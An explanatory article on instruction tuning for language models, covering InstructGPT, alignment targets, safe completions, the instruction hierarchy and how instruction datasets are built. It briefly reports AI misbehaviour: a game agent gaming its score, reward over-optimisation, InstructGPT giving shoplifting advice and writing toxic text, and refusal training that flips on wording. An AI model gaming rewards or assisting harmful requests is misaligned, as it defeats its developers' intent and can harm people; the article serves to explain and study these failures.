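# Instruction tuning as an alignment method for large language models: data, training and evaluation

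## What instruction tuning is and why language models need it

Instruction tuning trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what people ask. Developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further on example requests, each paired with a good response. Research groups worked out the method in 2021 and 2022, and it remains a standard step in building an AI assistant. It is also a method of AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems act as people intend, because a model without this training often doesn't do what its user asks.

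### A model that continues text

A language model assigns probabilities to text, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result, before any further training, is called a base model.

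OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, is a base model. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced a list of similar requests. The list, printed in The Decoder, starts with explaining the theory of gravity to a six-year-old and goes on to relativity and the Big Bang.

This is a reasonable prediction. On a webpage, a line like that may well appear in a worksheet or a list of essay questions, where the next line is another request. An answer is also a possible continuation, but pretraining makes it likely only to the extent that answers tend to follow such lines in the training text. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage.

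*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives more examples. When a prompt asked for a shopping list and then gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini, GPT-3 continued the recipe with its next step, baking the dish until the cheese melted. Asked what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem. On repeated tries, GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time, so it had the ability but did not use it reliably.

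### Pairs, roles and templates

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, write each pair as (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an instruction in ordinary language and *y* is the response the model should give. Training uses the same loss function as pretraining to raise the probability that the model assigns to each token of *y*, given *x* and the preceding tokens of *y*.

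An instruction-tuned model still works by continuing text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, stresses that this is true of all language models, whether or not they are trained for chat. Developers therefore need to write a conversation as one piece of text whose most likely continuation is an answer. To do this, they label each message with a role, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's. A "system" message, or system prompt, may come first. It contains background information and standing instructions from the application's developer, such as today's date or the tone to take, and the user usually doesn't see it.

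A chat template is code that turns these messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where each message starts and stops. In a training example built from the moon-landing request, each turn has a marker that opens it and a marker that closes it. The system turn comes first and contains "You are a helpful assistant". The user's turn contains "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old". The assistant's turn contains "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", which is the opening of the answer that OpenAI's tuned model later gave. In use, the software supplies everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces a closing marker. Hugging Face notes that templates differ between models, even between models tuned from the same base.

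Readers can watch a model learn this in an exercise from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, The RLHF Book. They tune a base model of about one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

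### Where it sits among other methods

Instruction tuning changes a model's parameters, whereas prompting changes only the text the model receives. Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better, so nobody has to write the ideal response. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the model attempt a task and rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

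Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the base stage. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning means training on supplied example responses of any kind. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs, meant to make the model follow instructions it has not seen before. It usually comes first, since people can hardly rank a model's answers while it is still responding with lists of questions. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

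In 2026, several developers, starting with Xiaomi for MiMo-V2-Flash, adopted a recipe that uses supervised training twice before any reinforcement learning. The first round produces one shared model. Developers then train a specialist copy of it for each domain, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, they use the specialists as teachers for a single student model, training it on the specialists' assessments of its outputs.

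### InstructGPT

By the end of 2021, researchers had tuned models, notably FLAN and T0, on large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. With InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, Ouyang and colleagues instead aimed to train models to do what users intend, including what they leave unstated. They called next-token prediction a misaligned objective. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the result as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product.

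OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a test to screen them. They wrote the demonstrations, which are the responses the model was trained to reproduce. A group this small may not represent users in general. The training set held 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. The contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction, and the other 1,430 came from customers. The prompts were somewhat less varied than the total suggests, because the researchers often made several training examples from one instruction by changing the worked examples that accompanied it. Most demonstrations were also very short, with a median length of 18 tokens for prompts that contractors wrote.

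Training had three stages. The first was instruction tuning on the demonstrations.

In the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. The reward model assigns a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to response *y* to prompt *x*. It estimates the probability that a labeler prefers response *a* to response *b* as σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and moves toward 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens.

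In the third stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trained it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the language model from drifting far from the supervised model, because a model that optimises an imperfect score too hard can learn to produce bad responses that score well. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text. The model after all three stages is called InstructGPT.

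Using prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, the researchers measured how often labelers preferred each model's responses to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised training only. On this measure, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. In direct comparisons between the 175-billion-parameter versions, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best such prompt.

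Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

### What the supervised stage did by itself

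These results come from the whole pipeline, and instruction tuning was only its first stage, though it achieved a good deal alone. Labelers ranked GPT-3 last, GPT-3 with the good prompt above it, the supervised model above that, and the models after reinforcement learning at the top. The first InstructGPT that customers could use, in early 2021, had only supervised training, and it worked well enough that the prompts people sent to it were used in the later stages. Supervised training of the largest model took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 60 for reinforcement learning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

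The later stages still added a lot. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time. This figure does not perfectly isolate the contribution of human comparisons, because the reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which the researchers had trained for fewer passes over the demonstrations and with some pretraining text mixed in.

Automatic tests on the largest models give more detail. Higher scores are better in every row, and the prompts for the first four tests included no worked examples.

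| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | With PPO | With PPO and pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, everyday inference (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers (%) | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
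| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Supervised training nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative, because the supervised model mostly avoided falsehoods by saying little. The share of true and informative answers jumped with reinforcement learning, but the size of the jump is doubtful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scoring overstated the gains of their PPO models, and they report "small but significant" improvements based on human ratings.

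The first four rows show where performance got worse. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, and worry that developers will avoid alignment methods that carry a high one. They discuss it as a side effect of reinforcement learning and tried to reduce it by mixing in pretraining text, which worked well on HellaSwag but only partly elsewhere. But some of the loss, including nearly all of it on DROP, had already appeared after the supervised stage. When the DROP prompts did include worked examples, the supervised model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 35.3, so at least on that test, supervised training seems to have changed how the model answered more than what it could work out.

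The tuned models had other faults that benchmark averages would not reveal. InstructGPT went along with false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. On the zucchini recipe, it did write a shopping list, but it began with the same line about baking as GPT-3 and made up most of the quantities. Following instructions more readily also made some of its responses more harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a string of unrelated questions, whereas InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT wrote text that was more toxic than GPT-3's, while the supervised model's was slightly less toxic than GPT-3's.

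In 2024 developers added reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to this recipe, and in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of it (Lambert and Timbers, 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*). The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lambert, estimates post-training at 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing by the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, and most of it goes to reinforcement learning.

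## What "aligned with user intent" means

InstructGPT's developers wanted a model that acts as its users intend. But what a user intends can differ from what they type, what would be good for them, and what is fair to everyone else.

Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed asks an AI assistant to write an angry email to the landlord and send it. Any angry email would satisfy the literal instruction. The tenant probably intends the email to get the heating repaired. The tenant's interests include staying on good enough terms with the landlord to renew the lease, which might call for a calmer email or waiting until morning. The landlord also has a claim not to be threatened or defamed. The instruction, the intention, the tenant's interests and the landlord's claim could each favour a different response, so a developer aligning a model has to choose among them or combine them.

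### Instructions, intentions, interests and values

The standard treatment of these distinctions is Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, separates six possible targets of alignment and argues that each of the first five is inadequate by itself.

The simplest meaning is that the AI follows the user's instructions, but it can take them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Researchers trained an AI agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it went around in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

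A system aligned with expressed intentions does what its user means. Gabriel notes that working out what someone means may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture that gives words their implied meaning. Pretraining on internet text supplies a lot of this background, which makes language models promising candidates for this kind of alignment. However, intentions can be irrational, misinformed or malicious, and a system that acts quickly or in an unforeseen situation may face choices about which its user has formed no intention.

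Gabriel then considers two kinds of preferences. Revealed preferences are those inferred from behaviour, such as what a person clicks on. But many sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour reveals little about what someone would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve. Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and had all the facts. Using these corrects for mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

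A system aligned with my interests does what is objectively best for me. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what that is than one might expect, because most accept that health, security, education and relationships are part of a good life. But even if stealing is in my interest, I'm not entitled to do it.

This leads to values as the target, where the AI does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". Gabriel prefers this target because it can combine the others. For example, a system could follow its user's directions except where they would harm someone else. The target also leaves open which values to use and who picks them. Gabriel argues that because people disagree, they should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to identify the one true moral theory.

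Later work mostly accepts the list and argues about what to do with it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats alignment with instructions and intentions as a possible step towards alignment with values that a society agrees on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers rely heavily on preferences in practice, and asks whether only the user's should count. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for the definition to be usable. It proposes that values are the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people about real choices they made and what guided them. The objection is fair for instruction tuning, because telling contractors to do what is morally right gives them little help in writing a good response.

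Gabriel also argues that somebody has to decide whose conduct is worth imitating, even if developers show the system examples of good conduct instead of stating principles. This argument anticipates instruction tuning, which might seem to let developers avoid stating any principles.

### Ambiguous requests and false beliefs

Some prompts make the user's intention obvious without containing an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a summary of a Broadway play followed by the words "This is the outline of the commercial for that play:". Other prompts contain a clear instruction, but the intention is unclear. For example, "Make this shorter" doesn't specify how much to cut or what to keep.

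OpenAI's labelers had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have got it wrong. OpenAI told the labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Skipping them was a sensible way to get clean data, but it probably removed many cases in which the best response would have been a clarifying question.

OpenAI now asks for more in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to the summary of the October 2026 version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the plausible readings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. Presumably it should ask more often when a wrong guess may be impossible to undo, such as deleting a file, than when the user can easily reject the result, such as a poem in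 the wrong style.

An instruction can also differ from the user's intention when it rests on a false belief. When asked about eating socks after meditation, InstructGPT ended its answer by leaving each person to decide why the practice mattered to them. This followed the literal request, but a person who sincerely believed in the practice would want the model to correct them if they knew the facts, so informed preferences seem to be the right guide. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model failed because few of its training prompts contained false premises.

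Ouyang and colleagues count truthfulness as part of what users implicitly intend, along with avoiding bias, toxicity and other harm. Truthfulness fits this definition easily, since nearly everyone who asks a factual question wants a true answer. Harmlessness fits less well, because someone who asks for toxic text does not implicitly want a refusal, which serves other people. Ouyang and colleagues handled this conflict differently in training and evaluation. In training they gave priority to helpfulness, because doing otherwise required difficult design decisions that they left to future work. In the final evaluations they asked labelers to give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness, which they said was what they really cared about.

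### Dual-use questions

Some questions can be asked for innocent or harmful reasons, and the wording doesn't show which the user has. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a question about the electrical circuit needed to ignite a firework material from 25 metres away. The user might be preparing a display or building a bomb.

OpenAI had trained its o3 model to refuse harmful requests. When asked in dry technical language about lighting a material at a distance, o3 gave a full answer with calculations. It refused a version that sought the same information but began by asking more bluntly how to light the material at a distance. Refusal training teaches a model to judge from the prompt whether the user means harm, then either comply fully or decline, so a small change in wording can switch the response from full compliance to refusal.

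OpenAI replaced this with safe completions, introduced in GPT-5. The training focuses on whether the response is safe, so the model has less need to guess the user's purpose. In the supervised stage, developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the remaining examples, so that the tuned model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. The model learns to answer directly when the request is harmless, give general guidance when the details would be dangerous, and refuse with a brief reason and some alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

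Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. One reward model scores how helpful a response is, *h*, and another scores how well it complies with the safety policy, *s*. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A thorough answer with seriously dangerous details might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe response that points the user to something useful might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for the highest reward of the three, 0.6. A response can also score high on helpfulness by serving the user's "underlying well-being and goals" without doing what the user asked. The reward therefore covers the user's interests as well as intentions, and the safety score limits both, largely to protect other people.

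On the fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give figures. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with the numbers left blank. A professional with a legitimate display to run would have got more help from o3, so this protection makes the model less helpful to honest users. Intent still matters when it is explicit. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it could otherwise provide.

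To test the method, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale of one to four, its safe responses scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher on malicious prompts. The gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one.

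### When the system prompt conflicts with the user

A company might use the system prompt to restrict its cooking app's assistant to cooking, and a user might ask the assistant for help with taxes. Their intentions conflict, and telling the model to follow intent doesn't determine whose it should follow.

The usual solution is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order, from highest priority to lowest: system messages from OpenAI, messages from the application's developer, the user's messages, and the output of tools such as search engines. If a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

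Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy in terms of sets of responses. Let *B*₀ be every possible response, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that would satisfy the role ranked *i*-th. The model works down the ranking, keeping a set of permitted responses:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer wants output in JSON, a structured data format, and the user wants it in French. Some responses satisfy both, so the model should produce one of those. If the user instead wants plain prose with no JSON, no response satisfies both, and the model should keep to JSON. Read strictly, the formula discards the user's entire request if any part of it conflicts with the developer's. But in Guo and colleagues' explanation, the model ignores only the instructions that conflict.

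A model can be good at following instructions and still lack a hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following (whether a model satisfies a given instruction) from hierarchy (which instruction prevails when two conflict). *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on conflicts over formatting, word choice and style. Some favoured the system message, some did the reverse, and for others the instruction's placement made no difference.

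Developers can train models to handle conflicting instructions. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on artificial conflicts to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. But a score meant to reflect users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on ChatGPT-like questions fell from 71% to 66%.

The hierarchy ranks instructions by how far the developer trusts their source, and this can work against users. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a customer may want a model that maximises the time users spend on its platform, which the users may not want. A model that follows the hierarchy will do what the customer wants unless a higher-ranking rule prevents it.

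### Whose intent a dataset encodes

Most of the people who will use a model take no part in preparing its training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'", and they describe how several groups influenced the result.

The contractors who wrote and ranked responses were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so even these few dozen people often had no single preference for the model to learn. Usually only one contractor labeled each comparison, so the training data mostly did not record these disagreements. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' guidelines and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the contractors' preferences partly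 reflected the researchers' own. The customers whose prompts OpenAI collected determined which tasks the model practised. Most of these customers were selected from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, which skewed the group towards the company's networks.

A demonstration records what a contractor, following a company's guidelines, thought a stranger wanted. For a request to summarise an article, that guess is probably close. The guess is less reliable on politics, health or religion, where the guidelines and the contractor's background matter more. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest training models that can represent different groups, but acknowledge that someone would still have to choose the groups.

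Developers have since made their own part in this more explicit by publishing their aims. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, lists "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach. OpenAI also divides authority. It sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

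The new Spec takes a position on whether a model should follow the user's intentions or interests. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions "only literally" and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In its example of an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret sending it, but must not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. In Gabriel's terms, the model should raise the user's interests and informed preferences, then follow the user's actual intention.

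Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the document solid overall but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A training set could have the same problem, since easy examples don't show how a model should respond to hard ones.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. This difference affects evaluation, because a reader can often tell from one response whether a model broke a rule but needs many responses in varied situations to judge its character.

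OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. OpenAI tested them against an earlier version and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. It says its models do not yet fully reflect the new version either.

### The argument for instruction tuning

In what follows, user intent means what the person making a request wants from it, including what the words leave unstated. Limits that protect other people are a separate matter, which developers add on purpose. With this target, the case for instruction tuning as an alignment method has four premises:

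1. The example responses show what the people asking would want.
2. A model fitted to them responds in the same way to new requests.
3. It takes on nothing harmful from the examples.
4. The tests in use would show it if any of these were false.

So a tuned model that passes the tests is aligned with user intent.

Most developers would add qualifications to this reconstruction, but stating each premise as strongly as possible is still worthwhile because a weak version would be too easy to refute.

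Premise 1 can hold even if contractors do not know users' unstated intentions and are not representative of humanity. For most everyday requests, people with different values can recognise a good answer. When a request is ambiguous or mistaken, the example can show a clarifying question or a polite correction. When reasonable people disagree, a published document can settle what the example should contain, and anyone can criticise that document.

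Premise 2 makes the method practical, because nobody can write a demonstration for every request. The best argument for it is that the base model has already read countless questions with answers and instructions with results. The examples therefore only have to show the model which kind of text to produce, rather than teach it what helpfulness is, and it can then produce that kind of text on subjects the examples never mention.

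The strongest support for premise 3 is that training examples are text that people can inspect. If a response is false, rude or dangerous, a person or another model can find and delete it. On this view, a model trained on carefully checked examples has nothing bad to learn from them.

Developers use programs to check exact requirements, people and other models to judge quality, and specialists to provoke bad behaviour. Premise 4 is that any failure serious enough to matter would show up in at least one of these tests.

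If the first three premises are true, the model is aligned whether or not anyone tests it. But nobody can check these premises directly for every request a model might receive, so in practice confidence in them comes from tests. If premise 4 is false, a tuned model may still do what its users want, but a passing score is no longer a good reason to think it does.

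## How instruction datasets are written

Every training example needs a request and a response. Developers have recast old academic datasets as instructions, asked people to write examples, collected conversations from chatbots, and had language models write requests, responses or both. These methods differ greatly in cost and in how closely the examples reflect what a user would want.

### Recasting academic datasets

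The first large instruction datasets reused existing datasets from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Researchers had spent years building these for tasks such as translation, summarising and judging whether a film review is positive. The datasets paired inputs with correct outputs but lacked instructions telling a general-purpose model which task to do.

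In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) added instructions to 62 datasets using templates, which are sentences with blanks for the data. They wrote ten templates for each dataset and picked one at random for each training example. The resulting model is called FLAN.

One of the tasks was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Suppose a dataset contains the sentences "Maria sold her car and now cycles to work" and "Maria drives her own car to work", labelled as a contradiction. Three templates could turn this one item into three training examples:

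| Kind of template | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | If "Maria sold her car and now cycles to work" is true, is it also true that "Maria drives her own car to work"? | No |
| Question with options | Read this: "Maria sold her car and now cycles to work." Can we conclude that Maria drives her own car to work? Choose from: yes, impossible to say, no. | No |
| Task turned around | Write a sentence that contradicts "Maria sold her car and now cycles to work". | Maria drives her own car to work. |

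The wording in the first row follows a template from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a similar model called T0. Wei and colleagues listed the options, as in the second row, because there are many ways to say "yes" and the model needed to know which answers would count. They also wrote up to three templates for each dataset that reversed the task, to add variety.

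Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote templates for T0, and the public collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Sanh and colleagues encouraged the contributors to be creative. In one template for spotting paraphrases, the user says they help run Quora and asks whether they can merge two questions.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) has many more tasks and fuller instructions. Its 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks, more than a third of them not in English. Each task has a definition, 57 words long on average, and typically a few examples of correct and incorrect output. An automatic test checked each submission, then one or two other contributors reviewed it, usually sending it back several times. Crowdworkers also checked the English tasks for unclear wording.

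In 2021 researchers did not know whether this training would help with types of task that the model had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues tested this by sorting their datasets into twelve clusters and leaving out one cluster at a time. Before testing a model on inference, for example, they removed every inference dataset from its training data, along with the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. Training on the same data without instructions gave much worse results, so training on many tasks could not by itself explain the improvement.

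Models improved when they were trained on more kinds of task. FLAN's average score on the held-out clusters rose as the researchers added training clusters, except when they added sentiment analysis. Wang and colleagues found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time they doubled the number of training tasks, up to the 757 they had for English. More examples of the same task made little difference, and performance levelled off at 64 per task.

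The evidence on model size was less consistent. Instruction tuning helped Wei and colleagues' models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar tasks but harmed those of 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion, so instruction tuning does not always harm small models. They attributed the gains to a different kind of pretraining and possibly to their more varied templates.

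Templates take little work because the answers already exist, but the resulting tasks have little to do with what users want. Few people ask a chatbot whether one sentence contradicts another. Researchers built these datasets to study particular abilities, and often chose tasks with short answers that a program can score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection is skewed towards short responses, whereas a user who asked about Maria would probably want to know why the answer is no.

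### Requests and answers from people

*WizardLM* (2023) points out two weaknesses of templated data: all the examples from one dataset share a handful of instructions, and each instruction usually asks for a single thing. But a real user, such as the tenant from the previous section, might type, "Heating off 3 weeks, landlord ignoring me. Need an email, firm but polite because I want to renew in March, keep it short." A template for a summarising dataset would never produce this request, which includes a task, some background, a tone, the reason for the tone and a limit on length.

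OpenAI's contractors wrote requests closer to this, but the company kept the data private. Others then made open datasets. In 2023 the software company Databricks released Dolly, about 15,000 instructions and responses written by its own employees. For OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages and rated one another's work. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, from people who received free access in return for permission to publish their logs. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counts all three among the datasets that depend on human effort, which it describes as time-consuming and labour-intensive.

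Instructions written for a dataset differ from requests by people who need help. An employee who writes "Suggest five names for a bakery" has no bakery and will accept any reasonable list. A user who has one may have already rejected the obvious names and not think to mention it. Logs of user conversations contain these real requests, including the vague and badly worded ones that a careful dataset writer would tidy up.

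The responses in WildChat come from ChatGPT. A log shows what somebody asked for, and their next message may show that they were unhappy with the answer, but the log doesn't contain the answer they would have wanted. The responses in ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, have the same problem. The model Vicuna was trained on 70,000 of these conversations. The people who post their conversations may not be typical users, and they may not choose typical conversations to post.

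The WizardLM paper also found that the ShareGPT requests were mostly easy or moderately difficult. It suggests this is because few instruction writers are experts and difficult instructions are tiring to write. That explanation is plausible for paid writers, but ShareGPT's requests came from users, who may just have had easy questions. If so, the dataset accurately represents what they wanted to ask.

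### Self-Instruct

Tens of thousands of human-written examples cost more than most university groups can pay. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, avoided most of this cost by having GPT-3, a base model, write its own training data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers and their labmates write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example. These form the initial pool.
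2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It puts them in a numbered list under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks", ending with an empty "Task 9". GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
3. GPT-3 judges whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
4. GPT-3 writes examples of each task. Normally it writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification it names the answer first and then writes an input to fit, because it otherwise tends to produce inputs that all have the same answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, most of its sentences had none.
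5. A program discards instructions that closely resemble one already in the pool, instructions that mention things like images or graphs, and examples that are malformed or contradict each other. The remaining instructions join the pool, and the process returns to step 2.

The second step uses GPT-3's tendency to continue a request with similar requests, which also made the model a poor assistant.

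The similarity filter uses a measure called ROUGE-L. Take two instructions with *m* and *n* words, and let *L* be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, the measure is

similarity = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

and Self-Instruct accepts a new instruction only if its similarity to every instruction in the pool is below 0.7. "Write a poem about the sea" has six words, and "Write a short poem about the sea" has seven. All six words of the first appear in order in the second, so the similarity is 12/13, or about 0.92, and the filter rejects the newcomer. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only the word "the" with the first instruction. Its similarity is 2/12, or about 0.17, and it gets through even though it asks for almost the same thing. The filter therefore guarantees variety in wording, and variety in what users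 might want only to the extent that the two go together.

This process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were right in every part.

Tuning GPT-3 on this flawed data nevertheless raised its ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9 on the English test tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. The improvement looks larger than it is, because the untuned GPT-3 tended to ramble without stopping. When Wang and colleagues had earlier given GPT-3 two worked examples with each task from the same test set, it scored 45.0 without any tuning. Much of GPT-3's gain from its own data therefore seems to have come from learning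 to give an answer and stop, which an example can teach even if its answer is wrong.

A second test was closer to what people use assistants for. The researchers wrote 252 instructions about things like email, social media and programming, and two of them graded the responses without knowing which model had produced each one. GPT-3 tuned on its own data did far better than GPT-3 tuned on the templated data from T0 or *Super-NaturalInstructions*. On the academic tasks, however, the version tuned on *Super-NaturalInstructions* had scored 49.5 and the self-trained version 39.9. This is good evidence that academic tasks were a poor stand-in for everyday requests, though NLP researchers had also thought up the everyday requests in this test.

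### Changing the steps

Three later methods keep the basic idea of machine-written data but change where the requests and responses come from.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks. The project's documentation, *stanford alpaca*, lists five changes to the procedure. The researchers replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, and wrote a new prompt that spelled out the requirements for an instruction. They had the model write 20 instructions at a time, stopped treating classification tasks separately, and asked for only one example per instruction.

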